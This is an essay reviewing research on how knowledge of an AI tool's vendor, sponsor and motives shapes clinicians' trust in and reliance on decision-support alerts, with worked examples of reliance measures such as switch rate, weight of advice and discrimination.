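# How Vendor Relationships and Perceived Motives Affect Reliance on AI Decision Support

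## The parties to an AI recommendation, and what relying on it means

AI decision support is software that recommends, warns or predicts while a person keeps the final decision. For example, a dermatologist judges whether a mole is malignant and then sees a program's rating, or a pharmacist checks a filled prescription while a program shows a second opinion on the screen. Doctors keep the final decision for ethical and legal reasons (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*), and also because the systems make mistakes. Users therefore have to decide in each case how much weight to give the software's advice. Its accuracy is one consideration, but users may also know or guess which company built the system, who paid for it and what those parties hope to gain, and these beliefs may change how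 they use the advice.

### One alert and five parties

In a hypothetical case, a doctor in a busy clinic has four minutes left in an appointment with a woman who has an irregular heartbeat and needs a drug to prevent blood clots. As the doctor is about to prescribe, an alert in the patient-record software recommends a specific brand of anticoagulant at a stated dose, with a button that fills in the prescription.

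The vendor is the company that developed and sells the alert. The sponsor is the manufacturer of the recommended drug, which paid the vendor part of the cost of building the alert. An opioid maker once paid for an alert in much this way. The user organisation is the hospital, which licensed the software and switched it on for its staff. The doctor is the user, and the patient takes the drug.

| Party | Money | What it can check | What an error costs it |
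|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Receives the licence fee and the sponsor's payment | The model, its test results, the contracts | Customers, reputation, perhaps damages |
| Sponsor | Pays the vendor; earns on each prescription | Its own drug trials; what it asked the vendor for | Little, unless the payment becomes a scandal |
| Hospital | Pays the licence fee | Results across thousands of alerts, if it collects them | Claims, and the cost of treating the harm |
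| Doctor | Draws a salary either way | The patient's record, a guideline, her own judgement | A complaint or a lawsuit |
| Patient | Pays for the drug, directly or through insurance or tax | Almost nothing | Her health |

The vendor knows most about how the recommendation was produced, while the patient knows least and suffers any injury. The doctor is between them in both knowledge and risk. She can check whether this woman's kidneys will tolerate the dose, but four minutes is too short to find out why this brand came up first.

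The sponsor's payment creates a conflict of interest, meaning that an adviser gains from advice that may not be best for the person advised. The alert can still be right, since the sponsor's brand may well be the best drug for this patient.

Medical professionals keep ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but the law on liability for machine-induced errors remains unsettled, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) reports that in an American Medical Association poll, clear liability rules came first among the regulatory steps that doctors considered essential for trusting AI. Workplace policies often leave responsibility unclear too. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells clinical software, only 22% of clinicians who knew of AI policies at their workplace said the policies set out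 the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools (*Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*).

### An attitude and an act

Most research on automated advice takes its vocabulary from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on studies of cockpits, ships and factories. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. The doctor trusts the alert if she expects it to help her treat this patient well. Reliance is a behaviour, and she relies on the alert if she lets it determine or shift what she prescribes.

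Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an act that can follow from it. People's beliefs (the alert has been right before) shape their trust, trust shapes their intention to follow the system, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Other writers have defined trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the risky act itself. Lee and See resist this because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using a system also change what people do. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will attribute the effects of these other factors, such as the workload from a crowded waiting room, to trust.

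Agreeing with the software is not enough to count as reliance either. If the doctor was already going to choose the same brand and dose, pressing the button changes nothing. Such prior agreement is common. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice. In 53% of the 5,352 decisions, the dermatologist's first answer, the advice and the final answer were all correct. Nobody can tell from those decisions whether the advice had any influence.

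The doctor can rely on the alert too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a wrong output that she could have rejected. For example, the alert's dose may be too high because the record lacks a recent kidney test, and she accepts it even though the laboratory printout is on her desk. Under-reliance means rejecting a right output that would have improved her decision, as when she dismisses a correct alert and chooses an older drug that suits the patient less well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines both terms in nearly the same way.

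Older research on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse, which Lee and See illustrate with real cases. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

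Clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice and sometimes accept wrong advice. When Küper's dermatologists started out wrong and the AI was right, they moved to the right answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 14% of cases (82 of 569). *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a quite different balance. Its 68 participants, mostly nurses, read 21 short fictional cases with AI recommendations. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, counting unanswered items as rejections. Much of the difference is probably because the dermatologists were specialists who had committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Both experiments recorded behaviour,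 but no real patient's care depended on it.

### Trusting without relying, and relying without trusting

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. The Royal Majesty's crew appear to have trusted their instruments and relied on them, while the paper-mill operators did neither. People also sometimes trust a system without relying on it, or rely on one without trusting it, and these cases are more instructive.

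A person can trust a system and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting another reason: a worker may think an AI agent is highly accurate but still do a task herself because the stakes are high or the work matters to her personally. The doctor might generally think well of the alert but want to work out the dose herself because this patient had a serious bleed last year. Ma and colleagues also watched 20 professionals do a data-analysis task with an AI agent, and found that their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

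Reliance without trust matters most in a hurried clinic. A doctor may have a low opinion of an alert and follow it anyway because she doesn't have time to look up the dose. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) report something similar among eight graduate students. The students expected AI tools to make mistakes but used them heavily because the tools were available at any hour and nobody would judge their questions. One said that when she was stuck at two in the morning, AI was her only option. The students were describing their own habits, in a setting where a mistake does little harm.

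Larger surveys suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker than their headlines imply. In ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of programmers use AI tools or plan to, while 46% distrust the tools' accuracy and 33% trust it. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), a poll of 519 clinicians by a commercial medical publisher, about seven in ten used AI at work, and 89% of the active users named lack of trust as a problem. But people can use AI without relying on its recommendations. A programmer can run the code before accepting it, and the most common uses that doctors reported to the American Medical Association were summarising research and writing up care, which are quite different from choosing a drug. Choudhury and colleagues measured reliance more directly. Their participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point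 scale, and still accepted half of the wrong ones. This is a pattern across the group, so it does not prove that the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI and with and without a time limit, and the experts relied more on the AI under the time limit. Some earlier experiments found less reliance under time pressure. The effort a tool requires may partly explain the difference. People in a hurry are less likely to use a system they must first set up, but more likely to rely on an alert that is already on the screen with a button under it.

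Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. Among Küper's dermatologists, trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) summarises other experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed people's reliance but not their trust. So a survey in which people say they distrust a vendor is weak evidence that they will ignore its product.

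### Judging the source when the advice is hard to check

The doctor can compare the recommended dose with a laboratory result, but she cannot inspect the data behind the model or repeat its comparison of brands, and she would not have the time if she could. Lee and See's central argument, which applies to people in her position, is that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully and the situation calls for more than following a procedure. Trust takes the place of supervision where nobody can practically watch the work.

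A user who cannot examine the output will base that trust on beliefs about its source. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Reputation and hearsay have a similar effect. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warning signals, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing.

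*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, cites earlier interviews in which pathologists said they weigh a colleague's second opinion by what they know of that colleague's experience, strengths and weaknesses. The pathologists wanted to know an AI tool equally well before using its advice.

Anyone looking for the source of a software recommendation soon reaches the vendor. A program has no intentions of its own, but Lee and See note that it embodies those of its designers, and they list purpose as one of three bases of trust, along with performance and process. Asking what the anticoagulant alert is for therefore partly means asking what its vendor wanted.

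Knowing that the manufacturer paid helps the doctor judge this vendor's anticoagulant alerts as a group, but it doesn't show her whether this dose suits this patient, because a fact about the source is the same for every output. She might still use it to decide which alerts to check more carefully, such as those that name the sponsor's brand, while accepting the same vendor's allergy warnings as before.

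### Direct causes, mediators and moderators

Knowing about the vendor might make people rely less on all of an AI's recommendations, or it might help them decide which ones to check. Psychologists use the terms "moderator" and "mediator" to distinguish kinds of effect, and Baron and Kenny (1986) complained in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* that their colleagues kept confusing the two.

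A direct cause changes the outcome itself. Time pressure was a direct cause in the pathology experiment, where imposing a time limit increased reliance on the AI.

A mediator is a link in the chain, and explains how or why one thing leads to another. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with a general tendency to trust technology relied more on the AI, and that this ran through their trust in the particular system. Trust in the system was the mediator. (Nobody assigned the doctors their temperaments, so this is a statistical pattern and weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give.)

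A moderator changes the strength or direction of the relation between two other things. Choudhury and colleagues found that people trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, and that the gap was wider among those with more than ten years of experience. Experience therefore moderated the relation between a recommendation's correctness and people's trust in it. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory, and it concerns trust ratings, not decisions.

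Knowledge of a vendor could act in any of these ways, with quite different consequences. In that study, participants accepted about 84% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. If a notice about the sponsor lowered both figures by 20 points, to 64% and 30%, people would be warier but no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap would still be 34 points. In a clinic where 90 alerts in 100 are right, the notice would prevent two wrong prescriptions and 18 right ones. Patients would be worse off unless a wrong prescription does far more harm than missing a right one. If the notice instead lowered only the acceptance of wrong recommendations, from 50% to 30%, the gap would widen to 54 points and patients would benefit without losing any right prescriptions. In that case, knowledge of the vendor would be a moderator of the relation between an output's correctness and the doctor's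 reliance on it.

Knowing about the vendor may change how often people follow AI, or how well they judge when to follow it. Surveys of trust can provide some evidence of the first effect. To measure the second, researchers must count how people responded to outputs already known to be right or wrong.

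## Trust in the tool and trust in its maker

Researchers who study trust between people have long treated motives as part of what makes someone trustworthy. Automation researchers adopted the idea, but it is somewhat hard to apply to machines, which have no motives.

### Three qualities of a colleague, three of a machine

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work on trust in organisations and reduced the qualities of a trustworthy person to three. Ability is the skill to do the job. Benevolence is how closely the person's motives match the truster's. Integrity means following principles that the truster finds acceptable. A colleague who looks after a doctor's patients while she is on holiday should know how to treat heart disease (ability), want the patients to do well (benevolence) and keep honest records (integrity).

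According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025), trust in this model is high when someone seems to have all three qualities, and a shortage of any one can weaken it. How much it weakens depends on how inclined the truster is to trust people in general. Whether she acts on her trust depends on the risk she sees, and the result changes her opinion of that person for next time.

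Lee and See adapted the three qualities to machines. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it.

| In a person | In automation | What the doctor might ask about the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often has it been right about doses? |
| Integrity | Process | By what rules does it choose a brand? |
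| Benevolence | Purpose | Why did the vendor build it, and for whose benefit? |

The vendor's motive belongs in the last row. One description of this basis of trust, which Lee and See take from a 1953 work on persuasion, is whether the trusted party has a motive to lie.

Lee and See's notion of purpose also covers whether people use the automation as its designers intended. A doctor who applies an adult dosing alert to a child does not, even though nobody's motives are in doubt. They add that operators who know the designer's intent will tend to trust the automation to achieve the goals it was designed for. That is reassuring only if the operator shares those goals. A doctor who learns that an alert was designed to sell a brand may trust it to do so without sharing that goal.

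A belief about purpose can also affect beliefs about the other two rows. Lee and See argue that people infer one basis of trust from another. A doctor who knows about the sponsor's payment may therefore guess that the ranking rules put the sponsor's brand first, and expect worse recommendations before she has seen any errors. People also infer a suspect motive from a tool's odd behaviour.

Motives may matter earlier with machines than with people. Between people, and especially in romantic relationships, trust often starts from predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other person's intentions. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which trust in automation developed in the opposite order, with faith important at the start and predictability last. Operators who read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Doctors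 usually hear what a new alert is for before they see how well it performs, so they may also begin by trusting its purpose.

### Designers and online vendors

Lee and See looked to the designers' intentions because they knew that purpose was the awkward part of their scheme. In a three-page article, *Trust in automation and automation designers*, Culley and Madhavan (2013) extend the point beyond intentions. Because people design these systems, the systems also reflect their designers' competence, biases and limitations. An operator who thinks about the designers therefore has reason to consider their skill as well as their intentions.

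Online commerce gave researchers a simpler case, because the customer is deciding whether to trust the vendor itself. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002) used a hypothetical legal-advice website to develop questions about a web vendor's competence, benevolence and integrity. They distinguished these beliefs from institution-based trust, the belief that laws, guarantees and similar protections make the web a safe place to deal with strangers. Lee and See draw the same idea from an earlier paper by McKnight and others (1998), in which regulation and legal recourse make trust possible by limiting what the other party can do. A doctor could thus doubt a vendor's goodwill and still expect decent behaviour, because the vendor could be sued over a fraudulent alert. This research concerns attitudes and stated intentions, and the participants had little at stake.

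Trust in a vendor does not automatically carry over to its product. Lee and See report that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on how supportive and fair they think it is. They also found no reliable relation between how trusting people are in general and how much they trust a specific partner. These findings are about people and employers, so they are only suggestive for software. They are still a good reason to ask users about the tool and the vendor separately.

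### What trust questionnaires leave out

Most studies don't measure trust in a tool separately from trust in its maker. One of the most widely used questionnaires on trust in automation comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They asked people which words they associated with trust and distrust, grouped the words by similarity, and ended up with 12 statements, some expressing trust and some distrust. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales complain that the tests used words while the questionnaire uses statements, and that nobody reported how the words were turned into statements.

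Chancey and colleagues (2017) started from theory and re-sorted the statements in an existing questionnaire on trust in computers to fit performance, process and purpose.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two questionnaires measure the same thing. They pooled answers from 129 undergraduates across four flight-simulator experiments with an imperfect alarm system. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers rise and fall together in the groups that a theory predicts. As intended, Jian's statements split into trust and distrust, and Chancey's into performance, process and purpose. But the two overall scores were only weakly related. Jian's trust statements predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, and the distrust statements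 predicted none.

So two studies can both report "trust in automation" but measure rather different things. The bigger problem for research on vendors is that a single score doesn't show why trust changed. Suppose that doctors rate the anticoagulant alert from 1 to 7, giving it 6 for performance, 5 for process and 5 for purpose, an average of 5.3. They then learn that the drug's manufacturer paid for it, and their rating for purpose falls to 2. The average drops to 4.3, just as it would if they had instead seen the alert get several doses wrong and cut their rating for performance from 6 to 3. The hospital would need to end the sponsorship in the first case and fix the model in the second, but it couldn't tell from the average which to do. A questionnaire that covered only reliability would probably miss the effect of the payment.

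A few of the distrust statements in Jian's questionnaire concern motives, mentioning deception and suspicion of the system's intent. But they refer to "the system" rather than its maker, and researchers who add up all 12 answers combine the answers about motives with those about dependability.

Some evidence suggests that ratings for purpose can change independently of other trust ratings. In one of the four flight-simulator experiments, a harder tracking task lowered participants' ratings for performance and process but left their ratings for purpose unchanged. None of the four experiments varied anything about the vendor, so they can't show whether a sponsor's payment would affect responses to the purpose statements. Other researchers have manipulated motives directly.

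Questionnaire statements about a system's purpose do not necessarily measure trust in its maker. Chancey's purpose statements were originally a measure of "faith", meaning trust in a system regardless of its past behaviour, which a user can have without any view of the vendor. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) compares several questionnaires built on Lee and See's scheme and shows how much their definitions of purpose vary. Chien and colleagues (2014) define it as the operator's knowledge of what the system is supposed to do. Only Körber (2019) defines it as "intention of developers", which is the definition a study of vendor motives needs. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measures perceived benevolence with statements about whether an AI assistant that explains Reddit posts has the user's best interests in mind. These statements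 are about the assistant, not the company behind it, and a user might agree with them just because the assistant is polite.

Vendors' own research sometimes measures trust even more crudely. Baltes and colleagues criticise programming-assistant studies co-written by employees of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Some of these studies treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. That measure would record high trust for a programmer who dislikes the vendor but accepts the tool's code to meet a deadline.

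### The bird app

Interviews avoid some of these problems because people can say what their trust is based on. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a research and conservation institution, makes the app. The researchers asked open questions about trust and sorted the answers by ability, integrity and benevolence.

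Users judged the app's ability mostly from experience, and many estimated that it was right nine or ten times out of ten. They did not know how the app worked, so they judged its integrity from the reputation of the Cornell Lab. Fourteen of the 20 users knew that the lab had made it. One said that Cornell did excellent work and reported trusting the app "for that reason".

Users inferred the app's benevolence from the birding community, to which they and the app's makers both belonged. One described birders as people who all try to be accurate and have nothing to gain from sabotage. Another contrasted the app with advertisements, and a third with voice assistants that might be spying on their owners. Merlin may also collect location data, but two users wanted theirs to go to science and conservation.

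The categories are hard to separate. Praise for Cornell's excellent work is at least as much about competence as about principles, and Kim and colleagues themselves attribute users' belief in the app's integrity to its makers' authority and expertise. Still, these users clearly considered the people around the app as well as the app itself, and what they found made them think well of its motives.

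Despite their goodwill, the app's users still verified its identifications. They checked whether a species was common in the area, compared their photographs with reference pictures and asked other birders. Some discarded any identification they couldn't confirm. Three users who knew little about birds admitted that they couldn't judge the app's accuracy. Their position is closest to that of a patient who can check almost nothing.

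The interviews are evidence of attitudes and self-reported behavior. Everyone interviewed already used the app and mostly liked it, a wrong answer usually just disappointed them, and there was no rival app from a distrusted company for comparison. The study shows that people infer motives from who made an app, but it can't show how much those inferences change what they accept from it.

### The argument that trust in AI is trust in its makers

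Some writers go further and hold that the makers are the only thing there is to trust. The argument can be laid out in steps:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect something of their motives or commitments.
2. Software has no motives or commitments.
3. So software is not a proper object of trust.
4. The people who design, train and sell software do have motives and commitments, and their choices shape what it does.
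5. Users who say that they trust an AI really do expect some kind of goodwill, and are not just predicting that it will work.
6. So what they trust, if their trust makes sense at all, is the makers.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger stops at the third step. He calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, a remark that *Keep Trusting* quotes and then argues against. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes how other philosophers get from there to the conclusion: people can trust an AI in a derived sense, through those who designed or tested it. The testers are easy to overlook, but a doctor who trusts an alert because a regulator examined it is trusting the regulator rather than the alert's makers.

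The argument's first step depends on how trust is defined. Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help, which a machine can meet without having motives, so anyone who accepts their definition can reject the argument at that step.

The evidence for the claim about what users expect is mixed. Merlin's users did think about the makers' goodwill. But Manzini and colleagues also cite research in which people knew they were dealing with a machine and still experienced the relationship as one of trust, and in which human-like behaviour made people trust it more. Those people seem to have trusted the machine itself. The argument is stronger as advice about whom to examine than as a description of how users think.

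Manzini and colleagues, who work for an assistant vendor (Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), reach a more moderate conclusion. They hold that users place trust in both the assistant and its vendor, and that trust in either can concern competence or alignment. Alignment means fit with the user's values and interests, and combines Mayer's benevolence and integrity. In their view, an assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users. To produce such an assistant, a vendor needs the competence to make it capable, and the competence, motives and commitments to make it aligned. A user's trust is justified when she has good evidence that all these conditions hold. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a longer report that covers the same ground, uses "alignment trust" for the belief that an assistant or its developers have the right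 motives. Both works are philosophical and report no experiments of their own.

### Relying on a tool without trusting anyone

People use kitchen scales without thinking about the manufacturer's character, because they have seen the scales work and expect them to keep working. Philosophers call this reliance, and several think it is enough for AI. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, argue that talk of trust in such assistants is misplaced. Simion and Kelp (2023), whose view Kara summarises in an essay for an AI ethics institute in Munich, still call any system "trustworthy" if it reliably fulfils its function within ethical bounds. *Caveat usor* (2023) allows for a kind of trust that does not involve motives, in which a person stops questioning whether a thing is doing its job.

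Manzini and colleagues reply that reliance needs regularity, which AI systems don't have enough of. Because these systems are opaque, learn from data, and meet situations nobody planned for, their past performance is a poorer guide than that of kitchen scales. That is true, but it only shows that relying on AI is risky. A farmer is also uncertain about the weather, and that uncertainty doesn't turn relying on the weather into trust.

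Users can observe only some of a tool's errors. If an alert recommends far too high a dose, the doctor may find out from a blood test or a bleed. If another brand would have suited the patient slightly better, she will almost certainly never know. Even after seeing the alert succeed a thousand times, she may still have no record of how well it chooses brands, so any confidence she has in those choices must come from elsewhere, such as the vendor, a regulator or the hospital committee that approved the product.

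The objection therefore holds only for outputs that users can check. Merlin's stricter users hardly needed to trust the Cornell Lab, because they confirmed each bird themselves. Their case fits a philosophical idea that Baltes and colleagues describe, which is that someone who monitors another party can be disappointed by it but not betrayed.

### Good intentions and bad tools

None of the users Kim and colleagues interviewed suspected the Cornell Lab of anything, but confidence in the lab's motives did not settle whether its app, Merlin, would work. When asked whether they would recommend it to a vet treating a sick bird of unknown species, several users had doubts. One pointed out that the app had probably not learned from pictures of sick birds and might do "something crazy".

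Manzini and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that trust in a vendor includes trust in its competence as well as its good intentions. Vendors of a medical product, for instance, should consult medical experts and be able to give technical assurance that the product is safe. A user who considers only whether the vendor means well is judging only part of its trustworthiness.

But even a capable and well-meaning vendor sometimes ships a product that fails, for example in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data. The assistant has to meet its own conditions for trust however good its vendor is, so the strong conclusion that there is nothing to trust except the makers does not hold. The doctor's knowledge of the makers is evidence about the tool, and she should weigh it against the tool's results where she has them.

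A vendor with bad or mixed motives can still make a good tool. Manzini and colleagues note that vendors have a commercial reason to serve users well, since satisfied users stay, but that this can conflict with other ways of making money. Their example is an assistant that seems to book holidays to suit the user while favouring airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Some of those bookings will still be good for the user. Similarly, if an alert recommends its sponsor's anticoagulant and that drug happens to be the best one for the patient, a doctor who trusts the alert blindly is right by luck. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers would call such trust well-grounded, because it matches the facts, but not justified, because the doctor had no good evidence for it.

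### Behaviour that the maker did not intend

Lee and See (2004) claimed that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, but they were writing mostly about automation whose behaviour engineers had specified. The claim is less secure for a model that learns from data. A blog post, *reasons not to trust ai*, predicts that developers' interests will drive an AI's behaviour, but a trained model can depart from those interests as well as from the user's. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained partly on a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss illnesses. It gives persuasive and dangerous advice that no doctor would endorse. The vendor neither wants this nor gains from it, so even a user who understood the vendor's motives perfectly would not have foreseen it.

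The defender of the argument can reply that people made the decisions that led there. They chose the forum as training data, decided how much testing was enough, and released the product. Users can expect vendors to look for unintended behaviour before release, watch for it afterwards, and take responsibility when it harms someone. Manzini and colleagues ask for much of this: alignment research, evaluation throughout development, and monitoring once the assistant is in use.

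With this reply, part of the argument still holds, but users have to judge the vendor's control over the model as well as its motives, because a vendor's intentions predict a model's behaviour only as far as the vendor can control it. In the anticoagulant alert, a fixed rule that puts the sponsor's brand first would reflect the vendor's motives. A learned tendency to recommend too high a dose for small, elderly patients would more likely reflect the vendor's limited control over the model, and the vendor might know no more about it than the doctor does.

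A tool may also have more than one maker to judge. Manzini and colleagues point out that one company may develop a model and another turn it into a product. The developer of the alert's model may never have heard of the sponsor, and the vendor that took the sponsor's money may have had no say in the model's training.

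## Measuring reliance: following more, or following the right outputs

A doctor's beliefs about who made an alert affect her patients only if they change what she prescribes. Researchers have several standard measures of what people do with an AI's outputs. Some of the best known count only how often people follow the AI, whether or not it was right, so they can't show whether knowing about a vendor helps people judge its advice better.

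### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to calculate. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define it as:

> agreement rate = decisions that match the AI's output ÷ all decisions

A hospital could calculate this from its alert and prescription records alone. But the figure includes every case where the doctor would have chosen the same drug anyway, a weakness that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

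The switch rate leaves those cases out. Participants answer alone, see the AI's output, and then answer again:

> switch rate = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. It isolates the AI's influence fairly well, but it doesn't match a clinic where the alert appears before the doctor has made a decision. People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

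For numerical judgements, such as a dose or the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, researchers measure how far people move towards the advice. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's advice and F the final estimate, then:

> weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer-risk assessments a weight of about 0.54. They also report that a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable when advice is independent and well intentioned, though working out how much a known motive should lower that weight requires a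 Bayesian calculation.

Small choices in the calculation can change the result. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the mean weight was 0.51 among people who changed their portfolios, but 0.41 when the 77 people who changed nothing were included as zeros. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the weight can also be unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had suggested 41% and the pathologist had gone from 40% to 45%, her weight would have been 5.

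Negative weights are especially relevant to vendors, because a person may move away from advice she thinks is biased. A pathologist who drops from 40% to 30% after the AI suggests 60% has a weight of −0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers often clip such values to zero. An alternative formula uses only the sizes of the movements and would give this pathologist 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI. Either practice would hide that a user was moving away from the advice of a vendor she distrusts.

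Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and none of these three measures takes the right answer into account. A doctor who switches in 10 of 20 disagreements has a switch rate of 50% whether she corrected ten mistakes or made ten. The pathologist's weight is 0.5 whether the true share of tumour cells is 60%, in which case she should have moved further, or 35%, in which case she shouldn't have moved up at all.

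### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

When researchers do know which outputs were right, they can calculate two rates:

> rate of following right outputs = right outputs that people followed ÷ all right outputs
>
> rate of following wrong outputs = wrong outputs that people followed ÷ all wrong outputs

A high rate of following wrong outputs indicates over-reliance, and a low rate of following right outputs indicates under-reliance. Discrimination is the rate for right outputs minus the rate for wrong ones. It is zero for someone who follows every output and for someone who follows none.

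Experiments that record a first answer can restrict the count to cases in which the advice could have changed the result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes, which come from earlier work by Schemmer and others:

| First answer | AI's output | Person switches | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
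| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives a rate:

> relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
>
> relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Ideally, a person would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who decides by tossing a coin scores about 50% on each. If a person's two scores add up to only 100%, that person is not telling good advice from bad.

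Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The rate of following right advice is the hit rate (H), and the rate of following wrong advice is the false-alarm rate (F). Two standard formulas then separate a person's skill from her general willingness to follow:

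> discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice regardless of its quality, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

Discrimination differs from calibration, which is the match between how much people follow a system and how reliable it is. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases with two options each, and a user follows 80 of its outputs, chosen at random. Her overall reliance matches the AI's accuracy, but on average she follows 80% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so her discrimination is zero. She makes 68 correct decisions on average, compared with 80 if she had accepted every output. A doctor could likewise accurately judge a vendor's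 general reliability and still not know which of its alerts to reject.

### Three vendor labels

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups of doctors see the same 100 cases with the same AI recommendations, 80 of which are right. Each case has two options, so a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. The groups differ only in the on-screen label about the vendor.

| Label | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Discrimination | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
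|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 15 points | 92% | 80 |
| B | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 15 points | 72% | 68 |
| C | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 65 points | 82% | 90 |

Doctors decide correctly when they follow a right output or reject a wrong one. Under label A, they made 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions, the same number the AI would have made alone, because they rejected four of its wrong outputs and four of its right ones.

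Label B makes doctors warier of all outputs. They follow 4 fewer wrong outputs but also 16 fewer right ones, so they make 12 fewer correct decisions. Their discrimination stays at 15 points. With Label C, doctors follow just as many right outputs, but the number of wrong outputs they follow falls from 16 to 6, so they make 10 more correct decisions.

Agreement fell under both labels, by 20 points for B and 10 for C, so a researcher who looked only at agreement might conclude that B was just a stronger version of C. Equal agreement rates can also hide big differences in accuracy. If a fourth label led doctors to follow 85% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, its agreement rate would be 82%, the same as C's, but they would make 74 correct decisions instead of 90.

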